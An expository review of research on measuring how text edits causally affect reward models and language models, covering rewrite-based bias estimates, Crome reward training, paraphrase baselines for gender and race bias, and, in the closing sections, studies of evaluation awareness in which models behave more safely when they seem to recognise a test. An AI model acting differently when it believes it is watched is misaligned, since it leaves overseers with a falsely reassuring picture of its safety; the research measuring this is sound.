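
The double-rewrite estimate is off by 0.5 for every review, so a larger sample doesn't help. The single-rewrite estimate is correct for the positive originals and averages 1.25 overall, an error of 0.25, so rewriting twice doubles the error. One could argue that an exclamation mark is part of sounding positive and belongs in the effect. The double-rewrite estimate would then be correct, but it would measure something broader than the reward model's preference for positive opinions.

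If the second rewrite polishes the text a little more than the first did, the harm is smaller. The estimate is too high for answers that started with the feature and too low for the others, but these errors cancel in a balanced dataset.

### Does length fool a sentiment classifier?

Reber and colleagues also tested RATE on a classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They treated its score for positive sentiment as a reward and estimated the effect of text length on that score. They assumed that the true effect was close to zero because the classifier is very accurate.

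They then drew 11 datasets of about 9,150 film reviews, each with a different correlation between length and sentiment. In one, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the most extreme, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

The naive estimate becomes less accurate as the link between length and sentiment gets stronger. Suppose the classifier scores every positive review 0.95 and every negative one 0.05, regardless of length. If 75% of the positive reviews and 25% of the negative ones are long, long reviews average 0.725 and short ones 0.275. The naive estimate is then 0.45, even though length has no effect on the score. In the experiment, the naive estimate showed a large effect of length, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

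In a similar test, they estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores for 5,148 answers while strengthening the link between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate grew, while both rewriting estimates stayed almost constant, with the double one steadier. A single rewrite therefore removes most of the error that comes from the choice of texts. The second rewrite is meant to remove the error the rewriter introduces.

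### Length bias in leading reward models

The same comparison changes the conclusions about several reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. The naive estimate overstated FsfairX's length bias. Another company had built OffsetBias to correct FsfairX's biases. According to RATE, OffsetBias had removed the length bias but had started to penalise complex answers. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complex answers.

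For eight printed sample answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, the estimated average effect of greater length on ArmoRM's score was 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. The two methods also gave clearly different results on the full dataset.

Length bias persists. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between length and score, even for models trained to have no length bias. But a correlation across many questions is a naive estimate of the bias, and lowering it can make the bias worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines a correction that cut this correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of chat questions. After the correction, three of four leading reward models had a stronger correlation than before among answers to the same question, now in favour of short answers. Training compares a language model's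 answers to the same question, so the correlation among those answers is the one that affects what the model learns.

RATE is cheap enough for routine checks. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o cost about $60, or roughly an eighth of a cent per rewrite. Newer models may better follow the instruction to "change *nothing* else", which would leave fewer unwanted changes for the second rewrite to cancel.

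### What a second rewrite can't repair

A rewriter can correct a typing error in one step, but it can't recover a fact it has deleted. Four of the eight forum answers were originally long. If GPT-4o had only tidied them, the single-rewrite estimate would have been too low, but it was 0.009, higher than the double-rewrite estimate of about zero. Shortening the answers may have removed useful content that lengthening could only replace with padding, though four answers are too few to be sure.

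An example with helpfulness is much clearer. The original, a summary of treatment options for anxiety, scores 0.164. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o writes "There are pills and talking", which scores 0.047. Asked to make that more helpful, it asks for more details about the pills, and this reply scores 0.040. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness, 0.117, is far more believable here than the double-rewrite estimate, −0.007.

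The rewriter was not given the question, which made recovery even harder. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a problem for complex features such as helpfulness. They also found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, and that models trained for safety tend not to make text less helpful when instructed to. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the rewrites and adjust the instructions.

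Rewriting twice doesn't help with a badly defined feature either. In one dataset of conversations, an assistant asks whether the user wants to fold clothes so that they are "always the same size". The dataset labels this neutral question negative. After two rewrites to change its sentiment, the question is about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". The question has no correct positive or negative version, so there is no true effect to estimate. Reber and colleagues say they use only datasets where the feature is well defined, but they also report sentiment effects for these conversations.

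Sometimes the rewriter can change a feature only by changing something more important. One reply in the same dataset lists what a degree in criminal justice enables people to do. GPT-4o made it negative by changing "able" to "unable", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the meaning, and the score returned to 0.109. Both methods give an effect of about 0.07, but the reward model may have scored the reply lower for being false rather than for being negative. The estimates agree because both rewrites changed whether the reply was true.

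*VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to find which irrelevant features sway language models that judge answers. It separates these two kinds of error: accidental changes to the quality that the judge is supposed to assess, as in the last example, and any other unintended changes. The paper proves that rewrites can still reveal the irrelevant features if both errors are small compared with the intended change. Checking this requires a way to measure the errors, such as the plain rewordings that researchers use as a baseline in medical tests.

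### Training on imperfect rewrites

Rewrites can also make a reward model less biased. This usually starts with a list of features that might bias it. *BiasReducer* (2026) considers seven, including length and formatting. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first searches for features that a reward model seems to favour. GPT-4o then adds one of them to the worse answer in a pair without improving its content, and the reward model trains on the result. But such a list may be incomplete, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) finds several biases even in strong reward models.

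Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to do without the list. Their method, Crome, changes only features that should affect the score:

1. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash names five qualities that a good answer needs, such as accuracy or conciseness.
2. It rewrites the worse of two answers to improve one quality, or the better one to weaken it. The reward model learns to prefer the version with more of that quality.
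3. A program pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question, and the reward model learns to score them equally.
4. An ordinary reward model scores all the new pairs, and the program keeps those on which it is unsure or wrong.

The third step deals with off-target changes. When Gemini makes an answer about global warming more accurate, the answer also gets longer, so the reward model could learn from the pair that longer is better. This step puts both answers under a question about computer cables, where neither is useful, and gives them equal scores. The equal scores teach the reward model that extra length has no value by itself.

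If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ converts it into a probability between 0 and 1, the loss for such a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The paper's formula for the total loss subtracts this term, which must be a slip, because training would then push the scores apart.)

Crome allows the off-target changes to differ between the two directions, while RATE requires them to be the same. But Crome relies on the reward model applying what it learns from useless answers to useful ones. A model could instead learn to detect irrelevant answers, give them all the same score, and keep rewarding length in relevant ones.

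### Crome's results

The table compares Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions. All three start from the same 9-billion-parameter model. The figures are the percentage of cases in which each model picked the right answer. reWordBench changes the RewardBench questions and answers in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better.

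| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench 2, average | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| Right answer shorter by 20 tokens or more | 65.3 | 68.6 | 83.1 |

The last row is the most direct evidence about length. On 1,105 pairs where a preference for long answers would lead to the wrong choice, Crome beats RRM by over 14 points. The advantage is just as large when the right answer is at least 100 tokens shorter.

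The other gains are less even. On reWordBench, Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but more than half of its average lead comes from three that add "jailbreak" instructions, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Crome did 31 points worse than RRM when the change added the wrong program after the right one and the right program after the wrong one. On the newer RewardBench 2, Crome's overall lead is under two points, and it did worse than RRM on maths and on following precise instructions.

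Srivastava and colleagues' figures show that adding tied pairs didn't always improve on training without them, although the paper says that every kind they tried did. On RewardBench, the unrelated questions raised the lead over RRM from 3.5 to 5.4 points, but two alternatives, one of them simple paraphrasing, left it slightly lower than with no ties. On reWordBench, the unrelated questions reduced the lead from 9.2 to 8.1 points. The paper doesn't report the length test without ties, so the improvement there could come mainly from the rewritten answers.

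The filter in the fourth step may also let errors through. If Gemini's "improved" answer is actually worse, a good reward model will disagree with the label, and the filter keeps pairs where the two disagree. Gemini's mistakes evidently didn't do too much damage, because Crome scored 87.9% on RewardBench in one run, while Gemini scored 85.0% when it judged the answers directly. The rewriting cost about $120, compared with $300 for training RRM.

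Srivastava and colleagues tested what a language model would learn from these scores by using each reward model to rank answers and training another model on the rankings. A judge compared the trained model's answers with those of a reference model. After a correction for length, the model trained with Crome won 59.9% of the comparisons and the one trained with RRM won 56.2%. The Crome-trained model's answers were 9% shorter than the RRM-trained model's, but it won 78.5% without the correction, so much of its apparent success still came from long answers.

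## Swapping a patient's gender and comparing with plain rewording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed a language model's answers about as often as paraphrasing one sentence did. They tested a model with 8 billion parameters on 919 questions. Swapping the gender changed the answer in 14.9% of cases (about 137 questions), while paraphrasing a sentence and leaving the gender alone changed it in 14.1% (about 130 questions). Without the paraphrases for comparison, the first result would look like a serious bias, because they had already removed the questions in which gender matters medically.

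A difference of seven questions could easily be chance. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference is significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.038), but not after correcting for the four tests in this experiment. Without the paraphrases, a reader would have thought the gender swap caused changes that are almost as common after any small rewording.

### One feature, many wordings

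A table can store gender as a single value, but a text expresses it in words. "A 28-year-old woman", "28F" and "she" all indicate that the patient is female, but a model may respond differently to each. Editing the patient's gender in a text therefore always changes the wording too, which makes the edit a compound treatment.

Medical researchers know this problem from surgery. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (2011), VanderWeele and Hernan imagine a hospital with three surgeons. A patient's outcome depends on the treatment *a* and on its version *k*, here the surgeon. Treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that the version makes no difference:

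Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every patient and any two versions k and k′.

If one surgeon is better than the others, the assumption fails, and "the effect of surgery" has no single value until we name the surgeon or average over all three. In text, different wordings play the role of different surgeons. Suppose a model recommends a clinic visit with a probability of 0.80 for "28M", 0.78 for "28F" and 0.70 for "a young woman of 28". The effect of being female is then −0.02 or −0.10, depending on which wording the editor uses.

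The sentences around the feature also matter. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports how far apart two demographic groups lie in a model's internal representations. When natural paraphrases replaced template sentences, the separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 18.8 to 7.6 for age in GPT-2 Small.

Yang and colleagues ask whether swapping a patient's gender changes the output more than a harmless rewording of the same size does. One could also use a single wording, or try many and check that the effect stays the same.

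### Paraphrases of the same size

Their method has five steps:

1. Swap the gendered words and calculate the share of tokens that changed.
2. Have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original until it has changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. After 50 failed attempts, keep the closest paraphrase that changed fewer tokens than the target.
3. Run the model on the original, the swap and the paraphrase, and record the probability of each answer.
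4. For each question, measure how far the swap moved the probabilities and how far the paraphrase moved them, and subtract.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

In one forum post, a 28-year-old woman asks about arm pain after sneezing. Swapping her gender changes one of the post's 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "a somewhat intense ache".

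The paraphrase must change as much of the text as the gender swap does, because larger paraphrases change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B's advice on whether a patient could manage at home changed in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%.

### A change that flips no answer

Suppose the model recommends a clinic visit with a probability of 0.95 for the original, 0.85 after the gender swap and 0.93 after the paraphrase. The answer is "yes" all three times, so the flip rate is zero for both edits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves:

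JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average. For the swap, P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10). The two sums are 0.024 and 0.018, which gives a JSD of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the paraphrase, the JSD is 0.001. This question therefore adds 0.020 to the evidence that gender matters more than rewording.

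The JSD requires answer probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. It also ignores direction, since a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 scores 0.021 too. When they expect a shift in one particular direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression, which for gender is

Δ = β · d + error.

Here d is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes them male. Δ is the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). In the example, Δ is 1.73 − 2.59 = −0.85. If a second patient, changed from female to male, has a Δ of +0.45, then d is −1 for that patient and β is the average of −0.85 and −0.45, or −0.65. Like double rewriting, this method compares two edited texts instead of an edit with its original.

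### Advice for a hundred patients

The baseline changes how we should read an earlier study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). It used 100 cases, half from cancer patients and half from a medical forum on Reddit. Llama 3 8B edited each case in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound unsure ("maybe", "sort of"), and making the language more colourful ("wow", "really"). Four models and 36 medical students then judged whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral.

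The students' answers changed less between the original and edited cases than the models' did. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influence models more than people, possibly because the models rely on these cues.

They measured agreement with mutual information, which is how much one answer tells us about the other. This measure is risky here because it is always low when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that says yes to 99% of patients and never changes its mind scores only 0.08 bits, while a student who says yes to half of them and changes a fifth of the answers scores 0.28 and looks steadier. The models' answers were lopsided in this way, because they hardly ever advised managing at home and nearly always recommended a test or referral.

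Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama 3.1 models and two baselines, the matched paraphrase and a fixed sentence added at the start, "A family member came with me to the appointment." For each edit, the table shows how many more answers about managing at home it changed, per 100, than each baseline did.

| Edit | 8B, against paraphrase | 8B, against sentence | 70B, against paraphrase | 70B, against sentence |
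|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Gender removed | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsure | 0 | +12 | 0 | +8 |
| Colourful | +17 | +26 | +2 | +10 |

They ran 120 tests against the paraphrases, covering four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. Five tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful language with the 8B model. Because the five measures describe the same answers, these five results reflect only two effects, one on managing at home and one on visits. The gender edits had no significant effect, even when compared with the fixed sentence.

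For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases matched the target size. The style edits were harder to match. The colourful version of the post about sneezing involved 222 token changes, nearly four times the post's length, but GPT-5.2's paraphrase made only 142. The extra changes may explain part of the effect of the colourful edits, though half of their paraphrases reached at least 97% of the target size.

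Comparing an edit with repeated answers to the same prompt would have been too lenient a test. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt, and the edit's effect exceeded this random variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Twelve of those 14 showed no significant effect when compared with the paraphrases, though some of the drop may be because the two tests use different statistics.

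The rewording baseline undermines only the explanation that gender causes the changes in advice. Models may still be less steady than people, and a model that changes its medical advice after any rewording is unreliable in a broader way than the original study suggested.

*Sense and Sensitivity*, a later paper from the same group (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares models with people more directly, using five models and ten physicians. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view on 91.7% of the original cases, but its accuracy fell by ten points when the language was colourful. On cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the edit, Qwen2.5 32B still lost 13 points of accuracy on average and DeepSeek-R1 32B lost 14, while the other three models lost between one and four.

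Choosing those cases guarantees that the physicians look steady, but it doesn't force the models to do worse. However, none of the four kinds of edit is a plain paraphrase, so the losses can't be attributed specifically to gender or tone. Across all the cases, DeepSeek-R1 lost more than 12 points on every kind of edit, which looks more like a general sensitivity to wording.

### Two checks with obvious answers

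Unlike LIBERTy's artificial CVs, these medical cases don't come with a known effect of gender to check against. Yang and colleagues therefore tried their method on two tests where the right result is obvious. In the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed its answer for 87% of patients and the 70B model for 96%, far more than after a paraphrase. In the negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. For the 8B model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046).

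A method that always or never reported an effect would have failed one of these checks. But detecting an edit that flips 87% of answers doesn't show that the method can detect one that flips 5%. In simulations, the JSD reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip rate and mutual information seldom detected them at a rate much above their false-alarm rate of 5%.

### Professors and nurses

With more data, the method does find gender bias. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios collection and asked two Qwen3 models which profession each one described. Changing the gender in a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 with both models.

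A shift of half a unit in log-odds would lower a biography at 50% to 38%, but few were near 50%. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so the shift rarely changed the answer. With the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer for only about 31 more biographies than the paraphrase did, a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

The regression can detect such a small shift because it keeps the sign of each change, so random changes mostly cancel in the average. If rewording randomly moves the log-odds up or down by about 2, the average over 4,472 biographies has a standard error of only 2/√4,472 = 0.03. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the 8B model's extra flips were no longer significant, but the regression still gave −0.55.

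### Pain treatment and other decisions

Results for race are harder to interpret. Q-Pain consists of 50 descriptions of patients in pain. An earlier study had found that GPT-2 denied treatment to Asian men more often than to other groups. Yang and colleagues found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups, but paraphrasing also had a significant effect in four of those five.

That shows GPT-2 reacts to rewording, but two significant effects can differ in size. The regression compares them directly. It found almost no disadvantage for Asian men compared with white men when measured against the paraphrase (−0.004, p = 0.43), and a small but significant one when measured against a fixed sentence (−0.087).

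DiscrimEval tests yes-or-no decisions about people whose age, race and gender appear in the prompt. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios and compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 variations. Changing his race to Black raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. But none of the 14 variations differed significantly from a matched paraphrase on either Llama model. Yang and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the original study, which found a similar pattern in a different model, Claude 2.0.

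The result is also weaker than it sounds because these tests ignore the direction of changes. Suppose the model starts at 50% in every scenario, and changing the race to Black always raises the log-odds by 1, while paraphrasing raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. The test finds no difference because both edits cause equally large changes, even though only the race edit consistently favours a group.

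Yang and colleagues didn't use the regression here because each variation is compared with a single reference person and has no natural opposite. A simpler check would still work. It would subtract the paraphrase's log-odds from the variation's in each scenario and test whether the average differs from zero. The gender swaps in the triage cases do have a natural direction, but the 120 tests don't use it either.

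### Why a null result doesn't clear the model

Small samples can make real differences hard to detect. Suppose a gender swap changes 10 of 100 answers and a paraphrase changes 6. The difference of 4 has a standard error of about 4, but the corrected threshold in the triage experiment requires more than 2.6 standard errors. The test would usually miss a true difference of this size.

The paraphrases may also change the meaning. A "fairly intense" ache is arguably worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a good doctor might respond differently. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning. Any such changes raise the baseline, so the test detects only larger gender effects.

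### What travels with a name

A significant result needs equal care, because two edits of the same size can carry different information. Many audits signal race through a person's name. In a test described in *AgentFairBench* (2026), four models rated 30 such names, and all four identified the intended race every time. One model also rated 93% of the names associated with Black people as lower in social status, while Qwen rated none that way. Two models also found the names associated with Black people the least familiar.

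A paraphrase that changes the same number of tokens carries none of a name's associations. If a name swap has a larger effect than the paraphrase, the model has responded to something about the name, which could be race, status or familiarity. Separating race from status would require names that differ in only one of the two.

The form of the question can matter nearly as much as the name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, who varied only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects nearly as large as the demographic effects.

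### Prompts that look like a test

Safety researchers face the same problem when they edit a prompt to look like an evaluation or like real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will make it look safer than it is. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests in several versions. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, 12.2% when told the situation was real, and 13.2% when told a grader would assess the response.

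Two nearly opposite messages had almost the same effect, so a belief about being tested can't easily explain both. Perhaps both make the stakes sound higher. Two other framings left the average at 18.1%, which suggests that adding text isn't enough by itself to make models refuse.

Nayan and colleagues also compared the responses to 120 byte-identical harmless prompts and found an average difference of 0.14 percentage points. They conclude that the framing caused the shifts on harmful requests. The control rules out noise in the experiment, but it can't show how models react to rewording because the prompts were identical. Matched paraphrases of the harmful requests would show this.

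Another of their experiments comes closer to such a baseline. Models had to decide whether they were under their developer's oversight, as in a test, or in real use. A neutral paraphrase of the question lowered accuracy significantly for 13 of 36 models and raised it for some others.

Models may also recognise the layout of a test instead of its purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with four kinds of prompt. She trained two probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to tell tests from real use in Llama 3.1 8B. She trained one only on exam questions and ordinary chatbot requests, and the other on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

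| Prompts | True context | Probe trained on two kinds | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of dialogues from a test set | test | 0% | 100% |
| Chatbot requests | real use | 0% | 0% |
| Chatbot requests rewritten as exam questions | real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on two kinds had learned the format. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chatbot requests in an academic tone, without the exam layout, the probe still classified nearly all of them as real use. DeepSeek-V3 had also filled in some of the answers, an off-target change that almost hid this result. Until Devbunova removed the answers, the probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten requests as tests.

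The probe trained on all four kinds may not have learned to recognise tests either. The first line of a dialogue contains little that would mark it as a test, so a score of 100% suggests that the probe learned to recognise each prompt's source.

Nayan and colleagues then asked models to classify the same four kinds of prompt. The best AUC was 62.2, where guessing gives 50. On ordinary transcripts, the best model had reached 71.4 and people 81.9. Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 67.6 to 50.8, so it had mostly been recognising tests by their format.

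*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker during evaluations. Telling the model in its instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The paper attributes the difference to the possibility that a deployed model is still being evaluated. An experimenter who treated the two phrases as interchangeable would get different results depending on which one they used.

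One alternative is to keep real tasks and change only their surroundings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes taking tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming assistant, and running them in an evaluation environment, which helps separate the effect of the task from that of the environment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a similar approach with GPT-5.2. On three measures of how often the model recognised or suspected a test, the rates in simulated use were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in handcrafted tests were.
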